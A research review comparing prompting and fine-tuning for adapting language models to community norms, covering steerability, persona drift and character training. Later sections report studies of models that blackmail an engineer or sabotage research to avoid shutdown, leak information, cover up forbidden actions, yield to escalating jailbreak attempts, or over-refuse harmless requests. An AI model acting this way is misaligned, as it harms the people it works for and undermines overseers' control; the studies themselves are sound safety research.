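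Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested how well prompting and fine-tuning extend to cases that the examples do not cover. They invented facts that no model could have learned in pretraining, then either put them in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on them. In one test, each fact gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, such as the director of a certain film. Asked for the name from the description, the model was nearly always right when the facts were in its prompt and nearly always wrong when it had been fine-tuned on them.

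Prompting was also better at combining two statements into a conclusion, though it had little advantage for categories with only one fact in the data. Fine-tuning matched prompting, and often did better, when the researchers had a model write out conclusions that followed from the data and added these to the training set.

These results favor prompting if a forum's norms work like rules that members apply to new cases. A model told in its prompt that answers need sources can apply that rule to a kind of answer that none of the examples contain. But a forum's taste in jokes may consist of many small patterns that nobody could state as a rule, and the invented facts do not test whether a model can learn those.

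The comparisons with equal numbers of examples make VASTU's result less surprising. Fine-tuning used so many more labelled comments than the prompts did that one would expect it to win whatever the model had learned in pretraining. The result also doesn't show that fine-tuning drew on knowledge from pretraining. Logistic regression learns about a forum only from the labels, and it still did better than the fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models when those models were given only the comment. The labels therefore contain enough information to explain the whole gain.

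A prompt would have to include all 4,000 of a forum's training comments to give the model the same information as fine-tuning. At 60 tokens each, that is 240,000 tokens. Models with the longest context windows can read that much, but each judgment would be expensive, and performance might decline, as it did elsewhere beyond 900 examples.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would use one open model, which researchers could both prompt and train, and one pool of labelled comments for each forum. Some forums should be large ones that must have appeared often in the model's pretraining data. Others should be small, and ideally a few should have opened after the pretraining cutoff. All the comments should also date from after the cutoff, so that the model can't have memorised their votes.

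For each forum, the researchers would draw samples of 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 comments. They would put each sample in the prompt of one copy of the model and fine-tune another copy on it. Both copies would give a probability that members approved of a new comment, so that a difference in strictness between the copies would not distort the AUROC. The researchers would have to search for good prompts as carefully as they tuned the training, or they could mistake a poor prompt for missing knowledge.

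Researchers should also test the model with only the forum's name, and then with the wrong name. If it judges comments from r/AskHistorians just as well when the prompt attributes them to r/science, the name is not drawing out any knowledge specific to the forum.

A measure from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, could help to distinguish drawing out from teaching. It uses the model's surprise at each label, in bits, just before the model trains on that label. From the total, one subtracts the surprise that the same number of new labels would cause the finished model:

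excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here ℓ₁ is the surprisal of the first label, n is the number of labels, and L is the finished model's average surprisal on labels outside the training set. If four labels have surprisals of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 bits and L is 0.6 bits, the model has absorbed 3.2 − (4 × 0.6) = 0.8 bits, or 0.2 bits per label.

When training draws out an existing ability, the figure per label falls steadily as the training set grows, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. When training teaches a new ability, the figure can rise at first, because the model has to see enough of the separate pieces before it can generalise. Donoway and colleagues report these patterns for arithmetic and reasoning. Teaching a model the underlying skill beforehand changed its pattern from the second to the first. Forum votes are much noisier than arithmetic,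 so the patterns may be harder to see there.

On a large, familiar forum, the experiment could turn out in several ways:

| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The forum's name alone works nearly as well as training on 4,096 comments | The model holds the norms, and a prompt can draw them out |
| Training on 16 comments brings most of the gain, but the same 16 in the prompt do not | The model holds the norms, but the prompts fail to draw them out |
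| Both methods keep improving at the same rate up to 4,096 comments | The examples supply the norms, and a prompt can convey them |
| Both methods improve, but prompting levels off much earlier | The examples supply the norms, and a prompt can convey only some of them |

Results from the small and new forums would test these explanations. If pretraining supplied the norms of r/AskHistorians, a forum that opened after the model's pretraining data ended should need many more examples than r/AskHistorians to reach, say, 90% of its own eventual gain. (Measuring each forum against its own best result accounts for some forums being harder to predict.) If the new forum needs no more examples, the model was probably learning the norms of both forums from the examples.

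## How earlier training limits what a prompt can change

Nearly every model that communities prompt has already gone through post-training, which taught it to act like an assistant and gave it a typical stance on many questions. When a prompt has only a weak effect, the cause may be this earlier training or a limit of prompts in general. If prompts are generally weak, a community that wants a closer fit has to fine-tune. If the earlier training is responsible, the same prompt could work better on a model with different post-training, and the remedy is partly up to developers.

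Prompts seem to move a model's values more easily in some directions than in others. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), prompts barely moved certain values, such as conformity, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh found self-enhancement values, such as power, the hardest to steer towards. In *Model vs. User* (2026), Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues simulated conversations in which a user and an assistant pushed towards opposite values. The side that matched the assistant's initial bias often prevailed. But a model could have picked up such biases in pretraining, so these results don't show that post-training is the cause.

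### How training turns a small reward gap into a strong preference

Post-training often includes the kind of reward training that Li and Liu's formula describes. For a given prompt, this training looks for the probabilities π that maximize

Σ π(y) · r(y) − (1/β) · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀(y) is its probability before this training, and the second sum is the KL divergence from the starting model, which acts as a penalty. A larger β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger training. (In the earlier formulas for DPO and for Li and Liu's argument, β stands for the reciprocal of this quantity.)

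At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no improvement. This requires r(y) − (1/β) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) to be the same for every answer, and solving for π gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( β · r(y) ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the expression for one answer by that for another removes Z and gives Li and Liu's formula in another form. If answers from one perspective earn D more reward than answers from another, training therefore multiplies the odds between the two perspectives by exp(β · D).

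Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend strict or relaxed rules on swearing, and strict answers earn 0.5 more reward. With β at 10, training multiplies the odds of a strict answer by exp(5), or about 148, so the model recommends strict rules more than 99% of the time. A moderator then writes in the prompt that the forum's members don't mind swearing. Before training, this prompt would have shifted the odds 20-fold towards relaxed rules, and the model would have recommended them 95% of the time. After training, the same shift leaves the odds at about 7 to 1 in favor of strict rules, and the model recommends relaxed ones only 12% of the time.

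The prompt in this example is as strong as before, but the model starts much further from what the forum wants. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this kind of training never reduces an answer's probability to zero if the starting model gave it a nonzero probability, so a strong enough prompt could still succeed.

The example also assumes that strict answers earn the same extra reward when the prompt describes a relaxed forum. If training included such prompts and rewarded relaxed answers to them, the gap would reverse, and training would make the prompt more effective. Whether this happens depends on the reward model, the separate model that scores answers. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) finds that ordinary reward models did not adapt to examples of different preferences in their context, while one designed to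 use such examples did. If training included no such prompts, the formula can't predict how the model will respond to them.

### What assistants lose compared with their base models

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between eliciting knowledge and steering a model with new information. A few solved problems in a prompt elicit arithmetic that the model already knows. One person's past survey answers give the model information it could not have known, and it has to use them to predict that person's next answer. The model can be confident about arithmetic from the start, but to predict a stranger's opinions it has to keep many possibilities open and narrow them down as the examples accumulate. The paper calls this ability in-context steerability.

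Researchers assembled more than 90 tasks that require a model to adapt to information in the prompt, many of them based on individuals' opinions and preferences. They compared the base versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with the developers' own post-trained versions. Each model read a task description and some examples, and the researchers used whichever of three prompt formats worked best for the post-trained models. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. On tests of general ability, also with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The post-trained models could therefore still use examples to apply knowledge they already had.

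Post-training often lowered accuracy only slightly. When the models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma and from 41.6% to 39.4% for Llama. Post-training could change confidence much more. The average gap between Gemma's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.015 to 0.223, although Llama's rose only from 0.012 to 0.024. As in the gardening forum example, overconfidence matters mainly when somebody needs to know the spread of opinion.

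As a remedy, Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning, a different kind of post-training. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many examples in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The model is trained only to predict the answers. For the first answer, it has only the description and the question, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. For later answers, it does best by also using the earlier examples.

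The method was tested on data from sources not used in training. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' predictions and the distribution of answers in international opinion surveys, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Base | Developer's post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

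Spectrum Tuning mostly preserved the base models' steerability and sometimes improved it. On multiple-choice tasks, its accuracy matched the base model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, was higher in 3 and lower in 2. On general ability tests, the tuned models did about as well as the base models but generally worse than the developers' post-trained versions, so a developer would give up some general usefulness in exchange for steerability.

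The method also worked when it started from the post-trained models instead of the base models. Averaged over all models and datasets, the divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when training started from the base models. Evidently, the models could still be made steerable after ordinary post-training. But this retraining used about 38,800 sequences, which may be enough to teach the skill again, so we can't tell how much of it remained after post-training.

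Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable view of post-training in *SimBench*. They tested how well 13 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted groups' answers to questions, scoring uniform guessing as 0 and a perfect prediction as 100. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions post-training lowered scores. In their statistical analysis, post-training added 6.46 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and subtracted 1.74 points by making their answers less varied.

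The two studies obtained predictions from the post-trained models differently. Sorensen and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to each answer, which exposes overconfidence directly. In *SimBench*, the post-trained models wrote out percentages, which were much better predictions than their probabilities. Some of the apparent damage from post-training therefore comes from how predictions are elicited, and a better prompt can fix it. That does not seem to work everywhere. Even the best models often did worse than uniform guessing on data about conspiracy beliefs, manipulative attitudes and ratings of jokes, which suggests that they may also predict r/2007scape poorly.

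### Training a model towards one side

Developers change many things at once during post-training, so comparing released models can't show which change reduces steerability. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolated one possible cause by training models towards one side of a disagreement. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that represent opposite poles of one of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. For example, the choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open reflects how comfortable people are with uncertainty.

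The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each of the 12 poles. They held back some questions for testing, including all those about work and family. A model counted as steerable on a question if it chose the matching action both when told to follow one pole and when told to follow the other. In a separate recognition test, the model only had to identify which action expressed each pole. The table below shows Llama-3.1's average results. The last column shows the effect of a later repair, in which the researchers trained the one-sided copies on recognition questions.

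| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either pole when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the action for either pole | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows the requested pole in its own words (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

One-sided training almost eliminated steerability on multiple-choice questions. Steerability had already fallen from 88% to 27% after 48 training steps of one question each. The loss was just as large on questions about work and family, so the model had not simply memorized answers to familiar topics.

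A developer can give a model a firm default without making it ignore prompts, at least in this simple setting. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, it chose the trained pole by default almost every time, however strong the training was. But its steerability stayed above 80% with the weakest training and fell below 25% with the strongest.

Reward training can give a model a strong default even when the preferences it learns from are not unanimous. One set of reward models was trained on preferences that favored the target pole on 75% of questions and the opposite pole on the rest. Under the strongest reward training, Llama still chose the target pole by default 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous preferences (92%). With a 55 to 45 split, it did so 70% of the time. If a forum's members are divided three to one, a model trained this way could present the majority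 view as the only one.

The free-form answers fit the reward formula less well. Models became less steerable as reward training went on, but those with the weakest training ended up among the least steerable. Free-form answers scored 4.31 out of 7 for following the requested pole at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000, whereas the formula predicts a higher score at β = 10. About 30% of the answers at β = 10 were malformed, so this training seems to have disrupted the models in a way the formula doesn't cover.

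#### Whether the model can't or won't

Dierking and colleagues examined whether the one-sided models could no longer recognize the answer the other perspective called for, or recognized it but did not give it. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed to recognize that answer, which supports the first explanation.

But the recognition score may not measure knowledge alone. A model that guessed at random would match both poles correctly on 25% of questions, so a score of 11% suggests that the model often picked the same action for both. It may have chosen the trained answer regardless of the question. The model could still argue for the opposite pole in its own words. When it was told to do so, its answers scored 5.12 on average, down from 6.28 but still above the neutral score of 4. The training seems to have fixed the model's choice of option more than it erased its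 knowledge.

The researchers' repair of the one-sided Llama models supports this reading. They trained the models to identify which action expressed each pole, without instructing them to follow either one. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90% after a few updates. The models mostly kept their trained default, except the one trained towards short-term thinking, which afterwards chose that pole only 35% of the time. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice with that kind of prompt.

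A smaller experiment with real survey questions weakens the case for a link between recognition and steerability. It used Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposing majority views. Training Llama towards one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't explain the fall in steerability. Recognition training again helped, raising steerability to 66% while the default stayed at 90%. Some of this gain may come from new knowledge, since the training examples showed the model which positions each group holds.

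Dierking and colleagues also propose changing the reward training. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training penalizes the model for departing from that mix. In the swearing example, if the target is an even split and this penalty has the same weight as the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the odds in favor of strict rules end up at about 12 to 1 instead of 148 to 1. In preliminary tests, a practical version of the method moved the model's default mix closer to the target. The researchers have not yet tested whether it also makes the model easier to steer with a prompt.

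### Making a prompt stronger without training

If earlier training outweighs a prompt, one could also amplify the prompt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, do this with contrastive decoding. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the custom system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The difference between the scores is the custom prompt's effect, and the method adds more of it:

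z = z(custom) + α · ( z(custom) − z(default) )

Here z is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, and α sets how much to strengthen the prompt's effect. At α = 0, the model behaves as usual. If the choice depends on a single token, α = 1 squares the prompt's effect on the odds. In the swearing example, the 20-fold shift would become 400-fold, and the odds would go from 7 to 1 for strict rules at α = 0 to almost 3 to 1 for relaxed ones at α = 1.

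Dong and colleagues tested five post-trained open models. One benchmark adds to the system prompt statements about a persona's personality, politics, ethics or attitude to risk, and scores from 0 to 1 how far they can shift the model's answers. With one statement, amplifying the prompt (α = 2) raised the score from 0.60 to 0.73 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B. With five statements and no amplification, Qwen scored 0.85, so a fuller prompt helped it more than amplifying a short one.

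Instructions about format worked best with an amplification strength (α) between 0.5 and 1, but behavior that conflicts with the role of a helpful assistant needed more. With an ordinary prompt to imitate a student who is bad at mathematics, Qwen-2.5-14B still answered 91% of school problems correctly. At α = 2, this fell to 11%. The model could evidently follow the instruction, although the ordinary prompt had almost no effect. One would expect this if post-training makes a prompt less effective without removing the ability to follow it, but Dong and colleagues did not test base models, so they can't show that post-training was responsible.

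Amplification roughly doubles the computation and requires access to the token scores, which rules out many closed models. It can also amplify unwanted effects. At α = 2, the same Qwen model did worse when told to imitate a good student, scoring 75.5% instead of 92.5%. When Llama-3.1-8B had to stick to one subject, α = 1 raised its refusals of off-topic questions from 18% to 61%, but lowered its acceptance of legitimate ones from 99% to 73%. A forum would have to find a suitable strength by trial and error, and nobody has yet shown that the method makes a model better at judging what a forum's members like.

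### Whether this happens in released models

Developers don't train assistants only on one side of one cultural question. Dierking and colleagues say that their experiments are not meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many objectives. Defenders of prompting could reply that varied training might leave a model just as steerable, or even more so, since assistants are also trained to follow many kinds of instructions.

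Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give this reply some support in *Value Drifts*. They post-trained Llama-3 and Qwen-3 base models on popular public datasets and tracked the models' stances on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning largely set the stances, often very early. Preference training then usually changed them little, because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets tended to differ in style, not stance. In the formula, D is close to zero for such pairs, so even strong training barely changes the odds between the two stances. When the researchers built pairs whose answers took opposite stances, DPO did shift the models' values.

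Training that covers many topics can still favor one style of answer. In WildChat, one of the fine-tuning datasets, 72% of the sampled answers on these topics were neutral. A model trained on such answers learns to hedge on every topic, so writing like any forum with blunt opinions goes against its training. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a model in which this seems to have happened. Activation steering moved an internal measure of partisanship by the same amount in the base and post-trained versions, but the base version then wrote partisan text while the post-trained version kept producing balanced answers.

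Other comparisons of released models give mixed results. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), most base models agreed with statements that contradicted what they had learned at least as often as their post-trained versions did. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose post-trained version agreed 18.1% more. The type of post-training may also matter. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) applied activation steering to successive versions of OLMo-3-7B. The steerability score fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.3 at the end of training on the branch for ordinary assistance, but rose from 4.2 to 6.4 on the branch for reasoning. Neither study tested prompts that describe a community's norms.

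A decisive test would follow the same model through its post-training. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 because their developers have published a version from every stage: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, compares 21 published versions from several model families. Researchers could use a similar set to study community norms.

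Researchers would ask the model at every stage of training to judge the same comments with no community named, with one forum's norms in the prompt, and with the norms of a forum that wants the opposite. They should record the odds the model gives each verdict as well as the verdict, because the odds can distinguish three explanations for a prompt's failure to change it. If the prompt shifts the odds by the same factor at every stage while the model's default judgments move away from the forum's norms, post-training has only increased the shift needed, and a stronger prompt could compensate. If the factor shrinks from stage to stage, post-training has made the model less steerable. If the factor is already small in the base model, the prompt was weak from the start. Fine-tuning the model from each stage on the same forum's data would also show whether prompting achieves a smaller share of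 fine-tuning's effect as post-training proceeds.

The hardest part would be prompting the base model fairly, since base models often fail to answer a plain question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* handles this by giving its base models three worked examples, once with their original formatting and once without it. In a test of community norms, every later version of the model would need the same examples, or the researchers could mistake the effect of the examples for an effect of post-training.

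## Whether adapted values last and carry over to new situations

In most comparisons so far, the model answered one question at a time, right after the prompt that described the community. An assistant on r/AskHistorians also has to apply the forum's norms forty messages into an argument, when members push against those norms, and when they make requests that nobody foresaw. A prompt that matches fine-tuning on a short test might fail under any of these conditions.

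Defenders of fine-tuning expect its effects to last longer than a prompt's, because changed weights affect every word the model writes, whereas a system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model reads as a conversation grows. Defenders of prompting can reply that moderators could repeat the prompt, and that a model fine-tuned on one kind of example may have learned to handle only that kind.

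### How a system prompt fades

A model tends to return to its default behavior as a conversation goes on. In a 2024 experiment cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself, and it drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Robinette and colleagues (2026), who found that models of several architectures followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. It also cites Yan and colleagues (2024), who found that models gradually stopped following the constraints a user had set and returned to their default responses. An assistant prompted to write like a member of r/2007scape would therefore probably return to polite explanations.

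Li and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is attention, which determines how much weight a model gives earlier text when it produces each new token. A 200-token system prompt makes up 20% of a 1,000-token conversation but only 0.4% of a 50,000-token one. But attention doesn't depend only on length, so a model can still give a short instruction a lot of weight.

Trained behavior drifts too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested whether the assistant persona that developers train into their models survives long coding sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. Of 23 leading models from ten organizations, some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Condensing a long session into a summary, as coding tools often do, did not reliably reset the drift. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens just before the test question restored the assistant's usual manner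 in every model. Repeating the instructions worked equally well on the same questions.

A reminder of a few lines restored a persona that had drifted despite training. A forum could easily insert a similar reminder every few messages. It might work less well for a forum's norms than for the assistant's usual manner, since post-training already favors that manner and may work against the forum's norms.

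The subject of the conversation also seems to matter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the default persona in the activations of three open models and detected drift most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. This seems to conflict with the drift in *ContextEcho*'s coding sessions, although those sessions were very long and *ContextEcho* measured behavior instead of activations. If the pattern holds, drift is a greater risk for an advice forum where members discuss their troubles than for a programming forum.

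### Characters trained into a model

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and training as ways to give a model a particular character. They tested 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one devoted to the flourishing of humanity. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained them in stages. For each character, they first wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements about how it behaves.

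The next stage was distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. A larger model answered requests with the constitution in its system prompt, and the small model answered the same requests without it. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to favor the larger model's answers over its own. In the last stage, introspection, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on these texts so that it could fill in details that ten statements leave out.

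To test how superficial the characters were, the researchers took 500 ordinary requests and added an instruction, in eight different wordings, to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier then guessed which of the 11 characters had produced each reply. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering preserved the characters much better in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B but did poorly in Qwen-2.5-7B. Training did best on average, and the full method improved on distillation alone.

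This result is less damaging to prompting than it looks, because a prompted model that drops its role when a user asks it to is following a reasonable instruction. A fine-tuned model has no role to drop, since the character has become its default. The test therefore shows more about what a model does by default than about how hard that default is to change. Moderators may still care about the difference, since they would not want any member to switch off the forum's norms with one sentence.

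Maiya and colleagues also tested the trained models under milder pressure. The original, untrained model answered a request, and a trained model then had to continue when the user asked to hear more. After distillation alone, the classifier recognized the character with F1 scores of 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. With introspection training added, the scores rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. Text in the style of a generic assistant can evidently make even a trained model revert towards its old default, and introspection training made this less likely.

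The characters mostly changed the style of answers, not their content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of Llama all declined in their own styles. It is a separate question whether a trained judgment, such as a sense of what counts as a rigorous answer about Byzantine taxes, lasts equally well.

### Long contexts and persistent pressure

Refusing to help with something harmful is a matter of content. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) measured how well prompts and training preserve such refusals. They started from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of the values Claude should act on. Claude Opus 5 used it to write about 18,000 documents, each either a conversation in which an assistant gives difficult advice or a story about an AI that behaves well.

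The researchers trained a small LoRA module on these documents and a second one on a control set about careful work, which had no ethical content. They then subtracted the second from the first to remove what the two shared, such as the format of the documents, and called the result a constitutional adapter. They also built a version that steers activations. None of the training documents contained a harmful request, so any success against such requests meant the training had carried over.

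The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B and various disguised harmful requests. In short contexts, a system prompt protected the model about as well as the adapters did. The researchers then inserted increasing amounts of unrelated text from digitized books between the system prompt and the request. The prompt protected the model less as the text grew longer, and eventually the prompted model did worse than an unprompted one given the same text. The adapters, which act on every token, continued to protect the model.

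Fine-tuning also helped much more than system prompts when an attacker adapted to the model's replies and escalated over many turns. Training on the constitution documents raised the rate of successful defense by about 15 percentage points, and subtracting the control module increased the gain to about 30 points.

In a simulated office, the model had access to email and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. The adapters almost eliminated the leaks. A prompt that summarized the constitution helped more here than one that only asked for safe behavior, and Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that such a prompt may work when it appears shortly before the decision. This is consistent with *ContextEcho*, where a short reminder worked. A fair test of adapters in long conversations would therefore compare them with a repeated prompt, because repetition would remove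 the distance that weakened the prompt in the book test.

At their normal strength, the adapters raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by roughly 10 to 18 percentage points and lowered its scores on coding and on using software tools. Their benefits were somewhat smaller and less consistent in three other model families. Post-training already teaches nearly every assistant to refuse harmful requests, so the adapters may have strengthened an existing behavior, whereas they would have to teach a forum's taste in jokes from scratch.

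### From survey answers to other judgments

An adaptation that lasts is of limited use if the model applies it only to questions like those it trained on. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training carries over to a different task. They trained a LoRA module for each of ten cultures on answers to the World Values Survey, then had the model judge whether texts were offensive by that culture's standards. The test contained 68,607 texts in the cultures' own languages.

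The assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B had an average F1 score of 30.0 out of 100 when the prompt named the country. After training on survey answers, it scored 28.0, or 29.6 when the researchers averaged three training runs. Training cut the share of unusable replies from 21% to 11%, but it did not make the model better at giving the right answer.

The survey answers also did little to make each module specific to its culture. A module that had learned Korean norms should judge Korean texts better than the Greek module does. Adilazuarda and colleagues divided each module's score on its own culture by the best score that any module achieved on that culture, then averaged the results. The average would be 1 if no module scored higher on a culture than that culture's own module, but for Llama's modules it was 0.76.

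They then added material from NormAd, a collection of everyday situations with the norms that apply to them, such as how to treat elders at a formal gathering. Llama's distinctiveness rose to 0.89 and its F1 score to 40.9. The same addition changed the F1 scores of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B by less than a point.

The distinctiveness measure is flawed because ten identical modules would also score a perfect 1. Qwen's modules scored 0.92 after survey training alone, perhaps only because they hardly differed. Llama's improvement looks more genuine because the rankings also shifted in favor of each culture's own module.

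A survey answer records that people value respect for elders but not how they expect a guest to show it, so situations would plausibly help. The training method may matter too, as it did in the CultureRL experiment. It is unclear whether Llama needed training to benefit from the situations, because the study's prompts named the country but described none of its norms.

### Events the model knows nothing about

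A new event is another test of whether adapted values carry over, because the model can't repeat what members wrote about it. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) studied Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram, and conservative and liberal Americans on Twitter. The events were the killing of civilians in Bucha, the bombing of a theater in Mariupol and the 2024 debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump.

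Gerard and colleagues adapted models either lightly, with a single sentence assigning a role such as a Russian military blogger with a pro-Russian perspective, or more heavily, by fine-tuning on posts the community had written before the event. They then suppressed the parts of the model most closely associated with the event. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about Bucha fell from 92.3% to 1.3%, and one model replied that Bucha was a town in Austria.

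The models next responded to descriptions of the events with identifying details removed. A classifier sorted the responses by how they handled the claim, such as calling it staged or pointing to a lack of official proof. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' mix of responses and the community's.

| Community and event | Not adapted | System prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
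| Russian bloggers, Bucha | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Ukrainian bloggers, Bucha | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Russian bloggers, Mariupol | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Ukrainian bloggers, Mariupol | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Conservatives, debate | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Liberals, debate | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Averaged over the six rows, a one-sentence prompt reduced the divergence on unfamiliar events from 0.435 to 0.127, and fine-tuning on thousands of posts reduced it to 0.107. Prompting therefore achieved 94% of the reduction that fine-tuning did. The prompted models were also nearly as consistent as the fine-tuned ones when they answered the same question five times.

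The researchers compared several wordings of the prompt and checked their choice against the communities' real reactions to Bucha and Mariupol, which may have inflated the prompt's results on those events. The check did not cover the debate, where the prompt still did as well as fine-tuning on average.

A more serious limitation is that these communities are large and vocal, with predictable stances. For Russian bloggers on Bucha, the classifier could choose between only two kinds of response, plus "none". A model trained on a lot of text about the war could predict how a pro-Russian blogger would react to any accusation, even without information about the event. With the same prompt for a forum of 3,000 gardeners, the model would have much less text to draw on. The experiment also tested only short responses to single messages, so it doesn't show how long the stance would last.

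### Training on examples and training on reasons

The type of training data can matter more than the amount. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, sabotage a competitor's research or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
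|---|---|---|
| None of the following | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behavior in nearly identical situations reduced the rate of misbehavior surprisingly little. The rate fell much further when the examples included ethical reasoning. The researchers produced that reasoning through prompting, by adding instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers. They then removed the instructions before training on those answers.

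The advice data differed most from the test, because a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, with no tools and no stake in the outcome. Even so, 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The advice also improved behavior more widely. Training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of those audits.

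In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of this material targeted the blackmail test, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that training aimed at harmlessness and so pushed the model in the same direction.

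In a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its training had tied its good behavior partly to its name. A forum that renames a trained assistant in the system prompt might therefore lose some of the behavior it was counting on.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about the same company's training. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions models that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

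The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over to new situations better than other training, and they warn that their tests can't rule out failures in untested situations. Lindsey complains that the training often doesn't carry over far enough. It is sensible for a community to assume that a fine-tuned model has learned the norms only for the kinds of situations in which somebody has tested it.

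### When a model goes through more training

Platforms keep training their models for new purposes, which can undo an earlier adaptation. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to show compassion for animals. They trained one version on documents such as institutional reports and another on questions paired with compassionate answers. On a 26-question animal welfare test, the version trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other scored 40.4%.

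Both models were then fine-tuned on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, no longer significantly different. The documents had also given the model about 27 times as many relevant tokens, which partly explains their early lead.

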